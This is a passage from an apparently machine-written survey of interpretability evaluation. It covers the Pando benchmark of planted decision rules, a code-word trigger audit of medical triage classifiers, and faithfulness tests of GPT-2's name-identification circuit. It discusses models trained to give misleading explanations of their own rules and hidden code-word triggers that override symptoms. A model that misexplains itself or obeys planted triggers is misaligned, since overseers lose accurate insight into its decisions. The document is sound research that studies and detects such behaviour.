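| No tool | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
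| Model's own reasons | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracer | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree vote | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

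When models explain themselves truthfully, asking them works best. It raises the score to 81.8%, 8.8 points higher than without a tool. That is still well short of perfect, probably because each explanation covers only the path that one case took through the tree, and ten tokens are often too few to finish the explanation. When the explanations are misleading, asking lowers the score by 1.9 points.

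Without truthful explanations, the two gradient-based methods add roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the circuit tracer range from 1.7 points worse than no tool to half a point better. The 90% confidence intervals for these averages extend about two points either way, so none of these three gives a reliable gain.

Every method does badly at depth 4, in large part because so few cases are visible. Ten random cases leave an average of 8.4 of the 16 end points without an example. Someone who knew every test in the tree and guessed wherever an end point had no example would be right about 74% of the time, compared with about 87% at depth 3. The best scores in the table are 61% at depth 4 and 71% at depth 3, so there is still considerable room for improvement.

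The differences are larger for field F1, also in percent:

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | All depths | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 92.5 | 75.5 | 44.5 | 34.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Model's own reasons | 97.8 | 79.3 | 44.8 | 40.9 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Gradient | 97.5 | 83.7 | 64.9 | 48.3 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| RelP | 98.6 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 56.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
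| Sparse autoencoder | 91.7 | 72.3 | 50.6 | 38.0 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracer | 86.2 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 37.3 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Tree vote | 93.0 | 76.2 | 57.8 | 45.0 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

At depth 4, RelP raises field F1 by 22.7 points but held-out accuracy by only 3.6. GPT-5.1 finds more of the right fields with RelP, but it still has to infer up to 15 tests from ten cases.

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. The best of its 78 versions beat RelP by one to two points, mostly by combining existing signals and rewriting the prompt.

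### The most that a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions. Let D be the visible cases with their answers, V the model's verbal explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Write best(…) for the highest accuracy that anyone could reach on new cases with the listed information. Then:

0 ≤ best(D, V, W) − best(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

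The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If a truthful explanation has revealed the whole tree, the answer to every new case is already certain, so the information is 0 and no tool can help.

The proof considers one new case at a time. Let *p* be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. The tool's output changes *p* to *q*, which can raise the probability of a right guess by at most |*q* − *p*|. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of |*q* − *p*| is at most the square root in the formula.

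The bound is informative only when the tool provides almost no new information. It allows a gain of five points from 0.005 nats of information, while the answer to a yes-or-no question contains 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely. At 0.69 nats, the bound allows a gain of 59 points, which is more than the 50 points between guessing and certainty.

GPT-5.1 does not make the best possible use of the ten cases. Tree vote scores 77.1% from the same cases, 2.1 points more than GPT-5.1 without a tool. Almost half of RelP's 4.7-point gain was therefore available without looking inside the model, at least to someone who knew that the rule was a tree. For models with misleading explanations, RelP is only 0.2 points ahead of tree vote. Field F1 is stronger evidence that RelP extracts something from inside the model, because RelP leads tree vote on this measure by 10.4 points for models without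 explanations and by 4.9 points for models with misleading ones.

### What the scores depend on

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance scores that each tool's output implies for the five two-valued fields in the car scenario. A useful score should be high when a field belongs to the planted rule and low when it does not. They measured how much of the variation in the scores each of three factors explains, adding the factors one after another:

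| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP's average score for colour is 1.8 when colour is irrelevant and 10.0 when it is in the rule. The version of the autoencoder tool that picks distinctive features scores each field by how many feature descriptions mention it. Its average score for car condition is 110 when condition is irrelevant and 123 when it is in the rule, while its score for colour is 0 in both cases. A reader of this output would conclude that condition matters and colour does not, whatever rule the model follows.

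Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods track how the model reaches its decision, while the other tools mostly reflect what the input is about. The evidence is good for RelP. When one model's rule uses a given field and another's does not, RelP gives the field a higher score in the first model about 90% of the time on average. The autoencoder scores do no better than chance.

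The analysis is less conclusive about sparse autoencoders themselves, because it scores the descriptions of their features. When the tool ranks features by gradient, the descriptions hardly ever mention a car field, so the scores are nearly always zero. The features could still contain information about the rule that their descriptions omit.

### Rules written into the prompt

Writing a rule into the prompt is an easier way to plant it. Zhong and colleagues rejected this for Pando because a tool could then succeed by reading the rule from the prompt. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, avoided the problem by explaining only the words of the case and leaving the rule untouched.

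The audit covers seven *typed decision models*, language models that return a probability for each allowed answer without generating text. Each test case pairs a routine medical note with an instruction, such as to classify the patient as needing immediate care if the note contains the code word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. One note that contains the word is about a minor sunburn. There are 300 cases, 50 for each of six kinds of rule.

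Delaunay first checked whether the models obeyed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they did. The figure before the slash is for a question with three levels of urgency, and the one after it is for a yes-or-no question. Each model's name includes its size, from 421 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Model | All six kinds | One code word | Either of two | Both of two | Lookalike word |
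|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.0 / 7.0 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 8 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 23.3 / 54.7 | 0 / 30 | 62 / 100 | 14 / 34 | 0 / 34 |
| d1-3B | 93.7 / 94.7 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 98 | 74 / 72 |
| Tev1-4B | 87.7 / 96.0 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 48 / 100 | 80 / 76 |
| Nimble-9B | 95.7 / 95.3 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 78 / 74 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 85.3 / 95.3 | 94 / 94 | 98 / 100 | 40 / 98 | 82 / 82 |
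| Clef-27B | 96.3 / 96.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 78 / 76 |

Without this check, an evaluator might treat "saffron" as the correct explanation of Laya-421M's answers, although that model almost never follows the instruction. The form of the question also matters. Tev1-4B follows the "both words" rule every time on yes-or-no questions, but only 48% of the time on questions with three options. In the lookalike cases, the models did worst with longer words containing the code word, such as "velvetwood" for "velvet".

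Delaunay then tested explanation methods on a sample of cases where the model had obeyed. If a rule has two code words, a method should rank those two words highest. The table gives the average share of code words among the top-ranked words:

| Rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Either of two | 64% | 74% | 98% |
| Any of three | 66% | 49% | 97% |
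| Both of two | 97% | 96% | 97% |

Deleting one word at a time fails on "either" rules because the other code word still triggers the rule, so the answer barely changes. SHAP avoids this problem by also testing combinations of deletions.

Even a perfect ranking cannot distinguish "either word" from "both words", since the two words get equal credit under both rules. To tell them apart, an evaluator can compare four versions of the note. Write *v* for the probability of "immediate" when the note contains the listed code words:

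interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

For a model that follows an "either" rule perfectly, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For a "both" rule, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In Delaunay's tests, a four-query check of this kind gave the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases.

Knowing the sign of an interaction can make a model much easier to predict. Delaunay gave other language models an explanation of Tev1-0.8B's behaviour, but not the instruction itself, and asked them to predict its answers on 55 notes. Gemma4-31B predicted 80.0% correctly both with no explanation and with SHAP scores for single words. Adding the signs of the interactions raised this to 98.2%. On the ten notes that contained only one of two required words, its score rose from 0% to 100%. Nimble-9B also improved considerably, but Gemma4-8B improved only slightly and Tev1-4B not at all. The experiment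 is small and covers only one model's behaviour. Its result matches the depth-4 results in Pando, where finding more of the right fields did little to improve prediction.

### Are planted trees too artificial?

The main objection to Pando is that randomly generated shallow trees may not resemble anything a language model learns naturally. Zhong and colleagues accept that the setting is simplified and do not claim that the models store their rules as trees. They argue that the negative results are still informative because each rule depends on at most four fields, which the input names explicitly, and tools that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

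This reply works only if the setting is easier for the tool in every way that matters, which is doubtful for sparse autoencoders. Zhong and colleagues planted the rules with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. But they used autoencoders trained on the original Gemma model, not on the fine-tuned copies. Those autoencoders learned their features from a model that already had the knowledge from its original training but did not yet have the planted rule.

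The rules are also arbitrary. Buying only cars with poor fuel economy, or black cars only with certain combinations of engine and drivetrain, matches no familiar concept that a feature description could name. By contrast, Gao and colleagues extracted faithful rules from classifiers that had learned ordinary tasks. They used an autoencoder they had trained themselves and fitted the rules to thousands of texts, instead of asking a language model to interpret ten.

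Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original Gemma, but the autoencoder tool still did not help. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because the autoencoders stayed the same. The results support the narrower claim that ready-made feature descriptions for ten random cases do not help GPT-5.1 find a newly planted rule.

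The success of the gradient-based methods may not carry over to real audits either. Each field in Pando has its own words in the input, so adding up the scores of those words gives a score for the field. If a model judged an applicant's reliability from the tone of a whole letter, there would be no specific words for reliability whose scores could be added up. In *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the researchers makes a similar point, trusts the negative results more than the positive ones, and recommends the benchmark mainly as a sanity check.

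*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on models with planted behaviour depend strongly on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests this by planting the same rules by different methods. It uses 80 of Pando's car-purchase rules and applies the same nine tools to the original models and the retrained ones.

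## The GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name

Researchers knew Pando's rules because they had trained them into the models. The model in this section, GPT-2 small, learned its task from ordinary text, without anyone planting a rule. OpenAI released it in 2019, and it has roughly 120 million parameters. After the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this and published a circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

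Researchers call the task indirect object identification. The name that appears twice ("John") is the subject, and the other name ("Mary") is the recipient. The reference rule has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored each prompt by its *logit difference*, the recipient's logit minus the subject's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to rating the recipient about 35 times as likely as the subject. The model gave the recipient, the correct name, the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

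### Twenty-six attention heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each. A head copies information from one position in the text to another. At the position that receives the information, the head computes a *query*, and at every position it could copy from, it computes a *key*. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, each at one position:

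| Group | Heads | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | just after the first "John" | record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | find the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | send the same signal, using the record above |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last word | pass the signal on, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
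| Name mover | 3 | last word | attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last word | take over if the name movers stop working |

Ablating all three name movers at once unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads started copying the name instead. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that the model does not normally use it.

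If GPT-2 small's circuit finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating the recipient's name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

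### Faithfulness as recovered logit difference

To test a circuit, researchers run the model while ablating everything outside the circuit. The crudest method sets the omitted outputs to zero, but later components may depend on their usual average size. Wang and colleagues instead used *mean ablation*, which replaces each omitted head's output with its average over prompts that mention three different names. These prompts follow the same templates as the originals, so the average retains the information that a name should come next but not which name appeared twice. They left the MLP layers, which process each position separately, active.

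*Circuit faithfulness* is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

circuit faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit / average logit difference of the model

The circuit's average was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%. Many later papers subtract the score of a fully ablated model from both averages before dividing, so that a faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model.

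Faithfulness differs from fidelity because it compares average logit differences instead of answers. Suppose the model's logit differences on five prompts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, while the circuit's is 3 on every prompt. Both average 3, so faithfulness is 100%. But the model chooses the wrong name on the fifth prompt and the circuit chooses the right one, so fidelity is 80% and error agreement is 0%.

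Wang and colleagues tested completeness as well as faithfulness, because a circuit can score close to the model while leaving out heads that the model uses. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference, closer than the full circuit. In the completeness test, the circuit and the model should still score alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their scores were similar when random sets of heads or whole groups were removed. But a search for the worst sets found some that left the scores up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

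*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied statistical tests to the same circuit. The circuit was clearly more faithful than random circuits, even ones that contained 90% of the model's connections. But it failed all three of the paper's strict tests, and removing about 20% of its connections had little effect. One of the strict tests is very demanding because it requires the circuit and the model to outscore each other about equally often. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail.

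### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied how it was measured. *Resample ablation*, which takes the omitted outputs from a single other prompt instead of an average, gave lower scores than mean ablation. The original test also ablated the circuit's heads at every position outside the prescribed ones, and dropping the distinction between positions lowered the score too. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised the score to a median well above 100%. The 87% therefore depends on the test method as well as the circuit.

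The faithfulness score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave this circuit a substantially higher score. In the five-prompt example, the second method gives a much lower score. The percentages are 75, 75, 75, 75 and −300, which average 0%, while the first method gives 100%.

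Scores also varied widely across individual prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, because dividing by it inflates any discrepancy.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single correct ablation, because the circuit's task depends on which one is used. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that information as well as choose the right name. Mean ablation keeps it, so the circuit only has to choose between names. They show the same dependence in a tiny model built to compute what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information but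 resampling preserves it, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

The choice of ablation method can also change which of two circuits looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made variants of the published circuit by swapping between a quarter and three quarters of its connections for the same number of others. They compared each variant with the original on faithfulness and how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. With mean ablation, the circuit rated more faithful matched fewer of the model's answers in 33.9% of comparisons, by an average of 6.6 points. With resampling, this happened in 4.4% of comparisons. The test somewhat favours resampling, because the researchers also used resampling to count the matching answers.

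### The worst inputs

An average can be high even if the circuit fails badly on a few prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ranked prompts by how far the circuit's output was from the model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model gives each possible next word *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the circuit gives it *q*(*w*), then:

divergence = sum over all *w* of *p*(*w*) · ln(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

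The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gave a word a probability of 100% and the circuit gave it 1%, the divergence would be about 4.6.

The researchers paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts for resample ablation, which gave a million pairs. They repeated the test with replacement prompts that mentioned the same place and object as the original, as in earlier work on this circuit.

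| Replacement prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

In the worst pair, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and the replacement prompt was "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them", which is a natural continuation of the replacement prompt. Some of the divergence therefore comes from the words that the ablation introduced.

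Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst inputs often involved romantic objects. Six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, and the other four mention a basketball. The pattern is less striking once repeats are removed, because one sentence about a kiss appears in four of the ten pairs. Three of the six different prompts are about basketballs.

The list for matching places and objects is better evidence. Eight of its ten different prompts mention a romantic object (four a kiss, three a necklace and one a ring), and the other two mention a basketball. The data set has eight objects, so if the object made no difference, about four of the ten prompts would mention one of the three romantic ones. In one prompt, Vanessa and Stephen have fun at the garden and Stephen gives a kiss. The model predicts Vanessa as the recipient, while the circuit predicts Stephen.

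In three of the ten cases, the replacement prompt happened to have the subject's name where the original has the recipient's, so the ablation itself supplied the wrong name. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, but they did not identify any.

The same method gave better results for another published circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. Its maximum divergence was 5.31 with any replacement prompt, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten worst cases.

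### How many samples bound a percentile

A sample will usually miss the worst input, but it can put a reliable upper bound on a high percentile. To bound the *p*-th percentile of the divergence, with *p* written as a fraction, an evaluator draws *n* independent samples, sorts their divergences from smallest to largest, and takes the value at rank *r*, where *r* is (*p* + ε) · *n* rounded up. The small number ε is a safety margin.

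The bound fails only if at least *r* samples lie below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability *p*, so the number B that do follows a binomial distribution, and:

Pr(bound holds) = Pr(B ≤ *r* − 1), where B ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*)

For the 95th percentile, with a margin of 0.04 and 59 samples, the rank is 0.99 × 59 = 58.41, which rounds up to 59, so the bound is the largest value in the sample. It fails only if all 59 values lie below the 95th percentile. The probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, so the bound holds with a probability just over 95%. With 58 samples, the probability would be just under 95%.

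Higher percentiles need far more data:

| Percentile | Margin ε | Probability that the bound holds | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

The samples have to be independent, but the million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 samples, which gives a bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 93.4% probability.

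A bound on the 99th percentile does not cover the remaining 1% of inputs. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on less than 1% of prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of those errors and still satisfy the bound. Ranking prompts by divergence may not reveal these mismatches either. If the model gives two names probabilities of 49% and 51% and the circuit gives them 51% and 49%, the model and circuit choose different names, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The model's answer is right in all 20 worst cases that the researchers list for this task.

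### A circuit that is right when the model is wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They took the model's answer to be whichever of the two names had the higher logit. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 new prompts wrong.

Under mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956. It gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In numbers of prompts, this is approximately:

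| | Model right | Model wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit gives the same name | 98,620 | 134 | 98,754 |
| Circuit gives the other name | 496 | 750 | 1,246 |
| Total | 99,116 | 884 | 100,000 |

Overall agreement is still about 98.8% because the errors are so rare. The three-step reference rule would score higher, at 99.1%, while reproducing none of the errors, much like the legal rule for the welfare benefit.

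The circuit is also more accurate than the model, giving the right name on about 99.4% of prompts (98,620 + 750) against the model's 99.1%. Zhou's advice to be suspicious of rules that outperform their network applies here, because the circuit gains its extra accuracy by failing to reproduce some of the model's errors.

Geng and colleagues reported that the published circuit matched the model's answers 99.00% of the time. They tested only 100 prompts, and at the model's error rate it would get about one of them wrong, so their result is almost no evidence of whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors.

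Circuits found automatically had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested three programs that find circuits. ACDC checks connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output, EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three are meant to find a circuit that matches the model's full output, including its mistakes.

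| Circuit, mean ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a coin toss would reproduce half of the errors, and none of these circuits manages that.

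Resample ablation raised the error agreement of the 26 heads to 40.6% but lowered their faithfulness to 0.644. The higher agreement isn't much of an improvement, because the circuit now also gave the wrong name on 8.8% of the prompts that the model got right. That is about 8,700 prompts, compared with about 360 of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced.

Low error agreement can arise without a special mechanism for errors. Let *d* be the model's logit difference minus the circuit's, which measures the effect of what the circuit leaves out. The circuit's logit difference is nearly always positive, so the model's is usually negative only when *d* is strongly negative. If the circuit's logit difference is 0.5 and *d* is −0.7, the model's is −0.2 and the model picks the wrong name. The model's errors are therefore concentrated among the prompts where the omitted parts lower the logit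 difference most.

### How a bone turns Sara into Courtney

Given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the circuit correctly answers "Sara", but the model answers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that, when restored, would make the circuit repeat errors like this one. They then traced the effect of those heads on 137 errors that the extended circuit reproduced and the original did not.

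In this example the wrong answer arises as follows:

1. Heads outside the original circuit read the object, "bone".
2. Their output changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney".
3. The S-inhibition heads then send a different signal to the queries of the name movers.
4. The name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy her name.

The last two steps take place in heads that were already in the circuit. To test them, the researchers inserted the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, leaving the keys and values unchanged. This was enough to produce the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

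For the first step, they replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack", while still running the circuit on the original prompt. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely, though not entirely, through the S-inhibition heads. The experiment does not show what about a bone matters.

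A second route runs through the recipient's name. In a prompt where the model answers "Vanessa" instead of the correct "Katie", heads in the first layer alter the keys at "Katie". A name mover then retrieves "Katie" less strongly and a negative name mover retrieves it more strongly, and both changes lower its logit. Inserting the altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The first route reproduced 120, so at least 18 errors can be reproduced by either route alone.

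The three-step rule ignores the object, but studies of this task have repeatedly found that the object matters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys", and on 19 of 255 prompts with other objects. They let the model continue the sentence freely and counted anything except the recipient's name as a failure, so these are not the same errors as Zhang and colleagues'.

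Removing one plausible cause of the failures with "the keys" did not fix them. An autoencoder feature with a label about cryptographic keys was active on nearly all of these failures, but after removing it from the activations, accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

### Adding 63 nodes

In this search, a node is one head at one kind of position, such as the last word or the recipient's name. Zhang and colleagues started from the 26 heads and considered 3,574 possible additions. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, tested those exactly, and kept the ones that most improved this score:

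score = error agreement − 8 · (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 points) − λ · (number of added nodes)

Correct agreement here means agreement on the prompts that the model gets right, and λ is a small penalty that keeps the circuit compact. The final version added 63 nodes, more than tripling the size of the circuit. The researchers then froze it and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong:

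| | Original circuit | With 63 more nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | 14.22% | 75.11% |
| Agreement where the model is right | 99.34% | 98.93% |
| Agreement on all prompts (calculated) | 98.60% | 98.72% |

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but lost 106 of its right answers, a loss of 0.41 points. Overall agreement rose by only 0.12 points, so an evaluator looking at that figure alone would hardly have noticed the change. On another 5,200 prompts the loss was 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had planned to tolerate.

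Adding almost any heads helps somewhat. Random extensions with a similar structure reached error agreement of 17.33% to 41.33%, with a median of 29.33%. About a quarter of the improvement could therefore come from making the circuit larger. The chosen nodes still did far better than the best random set.

The added nodes also helped under resample ablation, although the search had used mean ablation. Error agreement rose from 40.89% to 60.89%, and agreement on the model's right answers rose from 91.41% to 97.67%. This is good evidence that the nodes do not merely compensate for a quirk of mean ablation.

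The extended circuit is still a poor predictor of when the model will fail. It chose the wrong name on about 445 of the 26,000 prompts, and the model made the same mistake on only 169 of those, or 38%. The figure for the original circuit was about 16%.

### Are the errors only close calls?

The model's errors may be prompts on which the two names have nearly equal logits. Any small difference between the circuit and the model could then change the answer, and low error agreement would be weak evidence about what the circuit leaves out. To check this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a prompt to match each error, one that the model got right by the same margin to within 0.1 logits, and found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

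| Circuit and ablation | Right answers, matched | Errors, matched | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mean | 94.9% | 14.8% | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, resample | 71.3% | 40.0% | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| EAP-IG, mean | 81.9% | 42.4% | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| EAP-IG, resample | 73.4% | 51.8% | 46.4 | 21.6 |

Close calls explained very little of the original circuit's gap under mean ablation but more than a third of it under resampling. Some gap remained for all four circuits under every type of ablation.

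Matching prompts by the size of the model's margin cannot rule out a constant bias in the circuit towards the recipient. Suppose the model's logit difference is 0.3 on one prompt and −0.3 on another, so the margins are equal in size, and the circuit's logit difference is 0.5 higher on both. The circuit then picks the recipient both times, so it agrees with the model's right answer and disagrees with its error.

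To test this possibility, Zhang and colleagues ran a bias control that added a constant to the subject's logit on every prompt. They chose the constant so that the original circuit lost as many right answers as the extended one. Error agreement rose only to 20.44%, compared with 75.11% for the extended circuit, so a constant bias toward the subject explains little of what the 63 nodes contribute. A larger constant would reproduce more errors but would also turn more of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

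Some other remedies were less convincing. Replacing the omitted outputs with averages from the model's errors raised agreement on errors, but a constant shift towards the subject raised it at least as much. Giving errors half the total weight when ACDC searched for a circuit raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

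Zhang and colleagues also tested a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions by naming the next argument. It chooses among 14 names and is wrong on 35% of prompts, far more often than GPT-2 small. Random guessing would reproduce only about 7% of these errors. *Optimal ablation*, in the last row, replaces the omitted outputs with constants tuned to make the circuit match the model as closely as possible.

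| Circuit and ablation | Agreement where the model is right | Error agreement | Gap | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, mean | 77.1% | 35.8% | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| By hand, resample | 47.2% | 38.9% | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| EAP-IG, mean | 65.6% | 69.4% | −3.8 | −12.6 |
| EAP-IG, resample | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0.0 | −9.0 |
| EAP-IG, optimal | 89.9% | 60.0% | 29.9 | 25.9 |

A small gap can result from poor agreement on the right answers. For the circuit found by hand, resampling nearly closed the gap by destroying that agreement. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces most of the errors, but it misses about a third of the right answers unless the ablation is optimal, and then the gap returns.

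Six further settings come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created to compare methods for finding circuits. Its tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share *k* of the connections, the two main scores are:

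CPR = area under *f*(*k*)

CMD = area between *f*(*k*) and 1

CPR stands for circuit performance ratio and CMD for circuit-model distance. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1, which means that the circuit scores higher than the full model (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026). If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at almost every size, its CPR would be about 1.5, better than the 1.0 of a perfect copy. Its CMD would be about 0.5, the same as for circuits that recover only half of the logit difference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore recommends CMD for explaining everything a model does, including unwanted behaviour.

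CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two methods on twelve combinations of model and task. One method has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot, while the other does far better on CMD.

These are some of Mueller and colleagues' CMD scores on the name task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
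| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG, single connections | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

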